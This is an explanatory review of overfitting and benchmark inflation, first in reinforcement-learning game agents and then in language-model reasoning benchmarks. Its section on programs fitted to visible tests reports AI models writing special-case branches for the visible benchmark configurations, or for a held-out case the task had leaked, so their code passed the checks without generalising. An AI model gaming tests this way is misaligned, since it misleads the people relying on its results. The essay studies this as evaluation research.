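In 2018, several groups began to separate training levels from test levels. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents on a simple version of Zelda, in which the player has to find a key and leave through a door without being killed. The game has five levels designed by people. The researchers also wrote a program that generates new ones, and they raised the difficulty by a small step after each win and lowered it after each loss. These are the average scores after 60 million steps:

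| Training levels | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Level 0 | 6.97 | −0.45 | −0.53 | 0.07 | −0.58 |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 | 7.17 | 7.20 | 8.17 | 1.91 |
| Generated levels | 2.67 | 3.35 | 2.43 | 1.89 | 0.96 |
| Highest possible score | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

The agent trained on level 0 came close to the maximum score there but did worse than random button presses on three of the other four levels. Agents trained on generated levels did much better on those four. Yet on level 4, which none of these agents had trained on, the agent trained on four human-designed levels scored twice as much as the one trained on an endless supply of generated levels. A single test level is weak evidence, but another game gave a similar result. In Frogs, a version of Frogger, the agent trained on generated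 levels won 57% of new levels at the generator's highest difficulty but none of the five human-designed levels. It had overfitted to the generator, much as a helicopter agent can overfit to an inaccurate distribution of winds. In a third game, Solarfox, skills learned on generated levels transferred well to human-designed ones.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many levels an agent needs. They designed CoinRun, a game in which a character runs from the left edge of a level to a coin on the right and dies if it hits an obstacle. The training and test levels came from the same generator, so any gap between the two scores is due to overfitting. The table gives the percentage of levels completed by agents with a simple three-layer image network and by agents with a deeper one:

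| Training levels | Simple network, training | Simple network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks were almost perfect in training and failed a third of the new levels. Cobbe and colleagues describe overfitting as substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. That description fits the simple network better than the deeper one, whose gap between training and new levels had shrunk to 2 points by 4,000 levels. The deeper network generalised better, even though a larger network might seem more likely to memorise.

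The number of levels an agent needs depends on the task. In randomly generated mazes, the same researchers found a gap of 12 points with 16,000 training mazes, which closed at about 128,000. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) found that five random starting conditions were enough for a simulated arm to learn to throw a ball into a box, but 100 were too few when four wrong boxes were added.

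Zhang, Ballas and Pineau also tested directly for memorisation by corrupting the reward. They divided the possible states into three groups and multiplied the reward in some of them by a random number, which stayed fixed for each starting condition. Agents trained on one starting condition learned the meaningless pattern, but those trained on 100 had too many patterns to memorise and learned the real task as long as some of the true reward remained. Variety in training can prevent overfitting by making memorisation harder than solving the task.

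### Regularisation, randomness and entropy

Most reinforcement learning researchers had not bothered with regularisation, the standard set of methods against overfitting, because it brings no visible benefit when the training and test levels are the same. Cobbe and colleagues tried four such methods with the deeper network and 500 training levels:

- a penalty on large weights;
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training;
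- data augmentation, here by covering random rectangles of the screen;
- batch normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer.

All four methods improved results on new levels, though dropout helped less than the weight penalty. Combining the three methods other than dropout worked only slightly better than the best of them alone, so those three may all address the same cause.

Adding randomness to the agent's behaviour worked better than any of these. The researchers either replaced some of the agent's chosen actions with random ones or increased the entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy's probabilities spread out. The two methods gave similar improvements.

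Researchers originally used entropy bonuses to stop an agent from settling on a policy too early. Suppose there are two doors, and the left one pays 1 and the right one pays 2. If the agent happens to try the left door first, training makes that door more likely. Once it chooses the left door 99% of the time, it tries the right one only once in a hundred episodes and may never learn that it pays more. The bonus changes the objective to

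average reward + k × H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, and k sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(R(a)/k), where R(a) is its reward. If the agent's experience so far suggests that the left door gives a reward of 1 and the right door gives 0, the optimal policy with k = 0.5 still tries the right door 12% of the time. With k = 0.1, that falls to about once in 22,000 episodes, which is too rare to be useful.

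This optimum has the same form as the one for a KL penalty because an entropy bonus is a KL penalty that pulls the policy towards choosing uniformly at random. The KL divergence of a policy π from a uniform choice among n actions is ln(n) − H(π), so raising the entropy H(π) lowers the divergence by the same amount.

The CoinRun results are evidence that entropy can also make an agent more robust. This is probably because random actions take the character off its usual route, so the agent learns to recover from unfamiliar positions. The evidence comes from one game with three runs per setting, and Cobbe and colleagues had little success combining added randomness with the other methods.

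*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) was less encouraging. In its experiments, adding randomness did not necessarily prevent or even reveal overfitting, and agents with perfect training scores performed very differently on new tests. This is compatible with the result above, because random actions vary the agent's path through a level but don't change the layout, which the agent can still memorise.

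### Benchmarks that random search could solve

Some researchers tested benchmarks by checking how well a very crude method did on them. The earliest example comes from sequence classification, not reinforcement learning. In the 1990s, several groups were developing recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time, and compared their methods on tasks that required remembering something over a long sequence. In *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999) solved many of these tasks by repeatedly drawing all the network's weights at random, between −100 and 100, until the network classified every training sequence correctly.

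On one task, guessing took 6 attempts on average, compared with 1,600 for published methods. The network had only three adjustable numbers, and getting their signs right was almost enough, so there were only eight combinations of signs to try. On the parity task, where the network must tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, guessing took about 2,900 attempts, or 250 after the researchers removed some connections. The guessed networks also classified at least 99% of new sequences correctly, so a separate test set would not have exposed the weakness of these benchmarks.

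Schmidhuber and colleagues explained this success by noting that many settings of the weights solve these tasks. The tasks had seemed hard because gradient descent struggles with long sequences, in which the error signal fades as it travels back. They concluded that a problem that guessing can solve is not a convincing benchmark for that type of network, and recommended designing tasks on which random search fails. Guessing did much worse when they added noise to the parity task, needing about 41,000 attempts, and they considered it useless for realistic problems. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996), in *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, had used the same finding to dismiss the benchmarks behind rival methods before presenting their own network on a harder task. They had an interest in the result, but anyone could check it with a few lines of code.

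Gan and Isola's solution density, the share of random perturbations that improve a language model, measures something similar. They treat high density as a property of large pretrained models, while by the 1999 standard it would count against the benchmark. Both readings can be right. A language model with entirely random weights would produce gibberish, so solutions are dense only near the pretrained weights. High density there suggests that the benchmark requires little beyond what the model learned in pretraining.

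In reinforcement learning, the best-known case is Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. They worked on MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to make simulated bodies walk, and used linear policies, which compute each action as a weighted sum of the body's measurements, without a neural network. Their method is closer to evolution strategies than to blind guessing. At each step, it tries N random changes δ to the weights, each in both directions, and moves the weights according to the difference in reward:

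θ' = θ + (α/N) × Σ [r(θ + νδ) − r(θ − νδ)] × δ

Here α is the step size and ν is the size of the trial changes. The full method also divides the step by the standard deviation of the rewards, rescales the measurements and drops the least useful directions.

This method needed as little simulated experience as the best published methods, or less. On Humanoid, then considered one of the hardest tasks, it reached an average reward of over 11,500, the highest anyone had reported. Evolution strategies had taken about 10 minutes on 1,440 processors to reach a reward of 6,000. In half of its 100 runs, the new method reached that reward within 21 minutes on 48 processors, using about a fourteenth of the computation.

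The result could mean that random search is a good method, but if a weighted sum of measurements can get the highest score on a task, the task does not require anything more sophisticated. In his survey *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Recht concluded that the MuJoCo tasks were easier than people had believed and that having so few of them encouraged overfitting. In his view, the agents were exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning to walk sensibly. Some of the high-scoring humanoids had very odd gaits. Almost a quarter of the Humanoid runs learned slowly even with good settings, and comparisons commonly used fewer than ten runs, so they could easily miss this variation.

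### What language models have in common with game agents

The training distribution for a language model can be as narrow as those in the older experiments. Abdi and colleagues trained on 200 Countdown puzzles, as did Hoy and colleagues. A short program could have generated a new puzzle for every training step, just as CoinRun can generate an unlimited number of levels.

A training question is also as deterministic as an Atari game. The prompt is the same each time, and every token the model writes appears exactly as written, so a memorised answer would earn the full reward. The reward also doesn't depend on how the agent succeeds, so an agent that knows one safe route to the coin can earn as much as one that knows ten, and a model that knows one correct solution can earn as much as one that knows several. Finally, the test often closely resembles the training data, as when developers train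 a model on the GSM8K training set and report its score on the GSM8K test set.

The biggest difference between these agents and language models is pretraining. A CoinRun agent starts from random weights and learns everything it knows about the game from its training levels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve about half of MATH500 before any reinforcement learning. After Chen and colleagues trained it for 20 passes over the same questions, it scored only about 5 points higher on those questions than on MATH500. The CoinRun agent with 500 training levels and the deeper network had a gap of 19 points between its training levels and new ones. The tasks are very different, so the gaps are not strictly comparable, but the language model's results show no failure like that of the Zelda agent that did worse than random on new levels.

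Language-model benchmarks have also usually included a separate test set, which most game benchmarks lacked before 2018. A separate test set protects against simple memorisation, but not against the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues found. Their trained models would have looked successful by the standard measure in the game experiments, the average score on new levels.

Game researchers had less reason to measure coverage than language model researchers do. In a game where the agent can see everything relevant, at least one of the best policies always takes the same action in the same state. Variety helps the agent explore during training, but the trained agent does not need it. Variety in a language model's outputs remains useful after training, because users may want several different answers and a program that can check answers needs varied ones to choose from.

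### Which remedies carried over

Of the earlier practices, comparing new methods with a crude baseline has carried over most directly to language models. Schmidhuber and colleagues had recommended this kind of check, and Dufour and colleagues ran the same kind when they added fixed random numbers to a frozen model's token scores or took a majority vote over its answers. These crude methods often matched the more elaborate one, as crude methods had on the old benchmarks.

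Language-model researchers have also adopted held-out tests, including for choosing between checkpoints, as *PragReST* did in 2026. This guards against a selection bias that *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* had already criticised in game research, where researchers often reported an agent's best score from any point in training.

The evidence that varied training environments help language models is promising, but it does not isolate the effect of variety as CoinRun did by changing only the number of levels. The *ProRL* model of 2025, which trained on five kinds of task, began to solve some problems that the starting model could not. But its training was also unusually long, so the result does not show how much the variety of tasks contributed. The failure in Frogs is another reason for caution, since a model trained on computer-generated puzzles could become good at the generator's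 puzzles and at little else.

Sticky actions, which randomly repeat an agent's previous button press, rarely ruin a game because each repeat lasts only a fraction of a second. They have no obvious equivalent for language models, since repeating a random quarter of the tokens would ruin most proofs.

Entropy bonuses have a similar problem. Suppose a bonus leads a model to spread 1% of its probability at each step evenly over its whole vocabulary, most of which makes no sense in context. The chance of writing 1,000 tokens without drawing any from that 1% is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. That much randomness does little harm in a game with a dozen buttons. For a language model, it makes more sense to pull the policy towards the base model than towards random choice, because the base model's varied outputs are mostly sensible text.

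Li and colleagues' 2025 rehearsal method and the 2026 adaptive replay method both follow this approach by training the model to keep the base model's correct answers. Both improved on GRPO in their developers' tests, whereas rewarding variety directly made a small model far less accurate.

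## Retesting gains on new questions and in released models

Game researchers could generate new levels at any time to test an agent, but researchers who study mathematical reasoning have mostly depended on school competitions, which publish new problems every year. Many language models that scored well on AIME 2024 finished their main training before AIME 2025 was written, so testing them on both gives a rough idea of whether a gain carries over to new problems.

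### One set-up for every model

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested openly released reasoning models under the same conditions, using one type of graphics processor and one software package. They gave each model its own chat template and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens (4,096 for models built on Qwen2.5-Math). For each model, they tuned the temperature and top-p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens. Their grader accepted equivalent mathematical expressions as well as exact matches.

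AIME 2024 has 30 questions and AMC 2023 has 40, so one question is worth 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC. When researchers ran nine models 20 times each and changed only the random seed, scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. They call these figures standard deviations, but the largest are probably the differences between the best and worst runs. With independent samples on 30 fixed questions, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5/√30, or 9.1 points.

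Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore averaged ten runs on the small competition sets and three on the larger ones. Averaging ten runs reduces a standard deviation of 5 points to 1.6. But it doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. If a model would solve 30% of all possible AIME questions, its score on a random 30 of them has a standard error of 8.4 points, even if it gives the same answer to each question on every run.

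Settings that papers often leave out had effects as large as many reported gains. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved them by up to 8. A single model's score on AIME 2024 also varied by up to 8 points between computer clusters. Higher temperatures tended to give better scores, whereas the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in Karan and Du's experiments did much better at a low one. Perhaps the outputs of these reasoning models were already so narrow that some randomness helped more than it hurt.

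### Which gains survived

These are some of the retested scores, in per cent:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | RL | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| FastCuRL | RL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | RL | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | starting model | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | RL | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
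| Oat-Zero-7B | RL | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | starting model | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| s1.1-7B | SFT | 19.0 | 21.0 | 80.8 |
| OpenThinker-7B | SFT | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

R1-Distill-1.5B is a small model trained on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from further reinforcement learning, but the retest found no significant improvement. Of the models that started from R1-Distill-1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved clearly and consistently.

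Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is prone to overfitting, because its gains often shrank on AIME 2025. The evidence is stronger for LIMR, which gained 10 points on AIME 2024 and lost about one on AIME 2025, than for FastCuRL, which gained 7.6 points on AIME 2024 and 4.7 on AIME 2025. The difference between FastCuRL's two gains is about as large as its standard error, even counting only the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance.

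Memorization during pretraining could also explain LIMR's result. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of a problem's text and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LIMR's starting model, reproduced the rest exactly for 6 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and for none in AIME 2025. If it had seen the AIME 2024 problems in pretraining, reinforcement learning may have helped it recall them without itself overfitting to them. Recall cannot fully explain LIMR's gains, because LIMR also raised the Minerva score from 17.3% to 34.9%, and the starting model completed only one of Minerva's 272 problems.

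The supervised models improved about as much on the new problems as on the old ones, or more. OpenThinker gained 18.2 points on AIME 2024 and 18.7 on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this as evidence that supervised fine-tuning generalises better, but the models differed in their source of information as well as their training method. OpenThinker and s1.1 learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, while the reinforcement learning models learned from their own answers. Yue and colleagues found a similar advantage for distillation over RLVR. Eurus2 Prime, which Hochlehnert and colleagues list among the supervised models, comes from a paper on reinforcement learning, and it gained about as much on AIME 2025 as on AIME 2024. Open Reasoner Zero, also trained with reinforcement learning, went from 0% to 15.7% on AIME 2025.

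The same researchers looked for diversity collapse and concluded there was none, but their figures are less clear. DeepScaleR gained 6.1 points on AMC 2023 at pass@1 and lost 1.7 at pass@10. II-Thought, another reinforcement learning model, gained 2.5 points on AIME 2024 at pass@1 and lost 3.6 at pass@10. Both tests are short, so differences this small may be noise. Ten samples are also too few to contradict Yue and colleagues, whose base models usually needed tens or hundreds of samples to catch up.

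Later work supports the criticism of weak baselines. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the results in seven popular reinforcement learning papers with the starting models' official scores or their scores in the standardised retest. Most of the papers reported baselines that were far too low, and in several the trained model did worse than a properly tested starting model. Prabhu also co-wrote the *Sober Look* paper, so this is not independent confirmation. Wu and colleagues, a separate group, found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain on MATH500 only brought it up to what the starting model scored with greedy decoding and no chat template. None of this work tested whether supervised fine-tuning would keep its advantage without a stronger teacher.

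### Gains from random rewards

If reinforcement learning can raise a score by repairing the model's format or making its usual answers more consistent, it might not need a correct reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same questions but with different rewards. These are the gains on MATH500 from a starting score of 49.4%:

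| Answers that receive the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match the untrained model's majority vote | 27.1 |
| Answers that match a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Answers with something in the box where the final result belongs | 13.8 |

The results differed for other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters clearly improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards, and the Llama 3 models improved little or got worse with random or wrong rewards. On AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On AIME 2025, correct rewards worked clearly better, and the others changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

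Much of the random-reward gain probably comes from a low starting score. Training with random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points, from 49.4% to 70.8%. Without this training, the same model scored 64.3% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' retest and 69.0% when Karan and Du lowered its temperature. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original experiments, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. The set-ups differ, so these figures cannot show exactly how much random rewards added, but they suggest it was little.

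### Why random rewards might work

Random rewards should have no effect on average, because training pushes each answer up as often as down. Shao and colleagues think that a limit in GRPO, called clipping, upsets this balance. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token further once its probability has changed by a set fraction, say 20%. A 20% rise would take a token with a probability of 0.9 above 1, so clipping never limits its increase, but it does stop its decrease at 0.72. Likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely, which is a form of sharpening.

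Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of answers without it. If these accuracies had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised the total from 49.4% to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. The increase in code use therefore explains at most about half of the 21.4-point gain.

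Wu and colleagues propose contamination as an explanation for the gains. Given only the first part of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none and answered 2% correctly. The researchers then wrote a program to generate long arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model, random rewards gave unstable results without a reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse.

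The evidence that the model had seen MATH500 is strong, but the arithmetic experiment is a weaker test of why random rewards helped, because fresh arithmetic differs from competition problems in more than being new. The models' accuracy on it fell with every additional calculation step, and sharpening does not help on problems where the most likely answer is wrong. Random rewards could therefore fail on this task even if they work by sharpening. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours recall as the explanation, proposing that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

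In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject both explanations as incomplete. They calculate that the clipping bias is too small to teach the model anything by itself. Clipping does lower entropy, but in their experiments lower entropy alone was not enough to raise scores. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, which contamination of Qwen2.5-Math could not explain. Some of their models had already learned from a stronger one, which may be why their Llama results differ from Shao and colleagues'.

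In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens instead of questions and rewarded its responses at random. Its later accuracy depended strongly on whether the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern. The training inputs contained no real problem whose answer the model could recall, so the instruction must have brought out some useful behaviour, which the random updates then reinforced.

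*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, considers the question open because the experiments used different prompts, clipping limits and models. The explanations are also compatible, since sharpening makes a model's usual behaviour more frequent, whether that behaviour is good reasoning or a memorised answer. Correct rewards are still useful, as they worked best in Shao and colleagues' experiments and were the only rewards that clearly helped OLMo2. However, the results undermine the common practice of testing a new training method only on Qwen models and MATH500.

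### Small models trained on the test

The effect of memorisation alone is easier to see when researchers train on the test deliberately. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, did this with HELM-lite, a Stanford collection of ten tests. They fine-tuned small models on the test questions of nine and then tried the tenth, OpenBookQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about elementary science. One of these models was a version of BART, an older language model, with 69 million parameters. These are some of its scores beside the best on the public leaderboard, in per cent:

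| Test | In training? | Small BART | Best on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | yes | 88.5 | 80.9 |
| GSM8K | yes | 98.0 | 95.6 |
| MATH | yes | 93.5 | 92.0 |
| OpenBookQA | no | 0.0 | 97.2 |

The BART model beat the leaders on all nine tests it had trained on but scored 0% on the tenth. Random guessing would score 25% on questions with four options, so the model probably did not answer in the required form. Smaller and larger versions also scored 0%.

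Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that they designed this as a worst case. It shows that memorisation alone can raise scores on a public test, but not how often this happens. Contamination is also much harder to detect in a large model, because such a model can answer many of the new questions too.

### Programs fitted to visible tests

Searching against a visible test can produce a similar gap without any training. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to speed up programs for Apple graphics chips. Each search started from a working program. In every round, the model received the specification, the current best program and its test results, and proposed a new version. The new version replaced the old one only if it was correct and faster overall on the visible configurations, such as particular grid sizes. After the search, Gallego ran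 the final program once on a configuration that the search had not used.

The searches covered 22 tasks and produced 53 programs that ran at least 5% faster than the original on the visible configurations. Sixteen of them (30%) did not show a similar improvement on the held-out configuration. Of these, ten ran slower than the original, four ran at about the same speed, and two gave wrong results.

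The task descriptions required programs that worked for any configuration. In one cryptographic task, however, every visible case had a degree of 2, and Opus 4.7 added a fast path for that degree, which it described as "the benchmark case". The program became 8.1 times as fast on the visible cases but ran at 0.9 times the original speed on a case of degree 3. GPT-5.5's program for a mathematical transform was 2.95 times as fast on the visible sizes but ran at 0.23 times the original speed on the held-out size. *Metal-Sci* (2026) had already reported this second example.

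Gallego judged that two of the sixteen failures were real improvements rather than overfitting. They produced no measurable gain because the original program already used nearly all the available memory bandwidth. But four programs counted as successes only because the task description had revealed the held-out configuration and the model had written a special branch for it. When Gallego removed that information and repeated the searches, these branches disappeared. The exact percentage therefore depends on a few judgements, and each task had only one held-out configuration. Still, 37 of the 53 wins carried over, some to very different settings.

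Gallego also proves that this kind of search can inflate a score faster than choosing among candidates fixed in advance, because each new program can build on the results of earlier comparisons. If a search makes k comparisons on N test cases, and its programs can detect which case they are running on, the inflation can grow in proportion to √(k/N). The selection bias calculated earlier for the best of k fixed candidates grows only in proportion to √((ln k)/N).

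### How these failures differ from diversity collapse

All of these failures can occur without a loss of output diversity. In Gallego's experiments, the flaw was in the programs the search kept. The language models' weights never changed, so their answers were as varied after the search as before. The BART models failed because they had memorized particular answers. Seed noise comes from the test itself.

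Repeating a test with new seeds exposes a lucky run, and new questions expose memorised answers. Only repeated sampling can detect diversity collapse, but it would miss the BART models' memorisation, because they would have excellent pass@k at any k on the nine tests they memorised.

Narrowing and memorisation can also occur together. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data included MATH500 problems, random-reward training could both narrow the model's answers and make a memorised answer the most common one. A higher MATH500 score would then reflect both effects, and only a test with new problems and repeated sampling could begin to separate them.

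### Gaps in released models

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. TechCrunch later reported that the released version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Part of the cause is known, because Meta mentioned the tuning in its announcement. But Singh and colleagues also found that Meta had tested 27 private variants, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap came from the tuning and how much from picking the best variant. The experimental version may also have been better at producing answers people prefer, which is what the Arena measures. The comparison misled readers mainly because they could not download the version that received the score.

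*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced test questions. This establishes that the questions were in the model's training data, which a gap between two scores could not do. It doesn't show whether Baidu put them there on purpose or collected them with the rest of the web.

Other gaps are harder to interpret. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' retest, OpenThinker2 scored 53.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 30.5% for its predecessor, OpenThinker, but its score was lower on MATH500 (81.6%, down from 88.3%) and OlympiadBench (46.9%, down from 55.6%). The developers' announcement did not include the two benchmarks with declines, which Hochlehnert and colleagues read as a sign that the developers had chosen training data to suit the benchmarks it did include. But OpenThinker2 also gained 15 points on AIME 2025. It might have learned more about one style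 of competition at the expense of others, or it might need different settings on the tests where it did worse.

A model's score can vary greatly even when its weights stay the same. The ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for one model on the same day. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the tasks and manages the model's notes. For the higher score, the harness used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

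Outsiders can therefore usually show that a gap exists, but not what caused it. To find the cause, they would need at least the training data, the model from before the training stage being examined, and the number of versions the developer tried. Developers rarely publish all three.

### Rising scores on hidden tests

Results on ARC-AGI-3 are also some of the best evidence that not all progress on benchmarks is overfitting. The benchmark consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. Official scores come from a semi-private set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness in September.

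Recall of published answers cannot explain this 62-point rise, because the games in the official set were not public. The rise is also too large to come from luck in choosing among similar models. Sharpening whole answers is a poor explanation, because a model that almost never finishes a game has hardly any successful attempts to favour. Better reliability at single steps may have contributed, as in the earlier example of a 20-step task, but even then, a model that can now finish unfamiliar games has gained something useful.

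Even with a hidden set, developers can prepare their models using the public games or similar ones they build, as they prepared earlier models for multiple-choice questions. A semi-private set also passes through the developers' servers whenever their models take the test, so its secrecy depends partly on how they handle the data. Testing the models on new games by other designers would show how broadly the skill applies.

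Most importantly, the rise appears across models from different companies, which also differ in size, pretraining and later training. The comparison does not isolate any one training stage, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular gain from reinforcement learning or weight search comes from narrower outputs.
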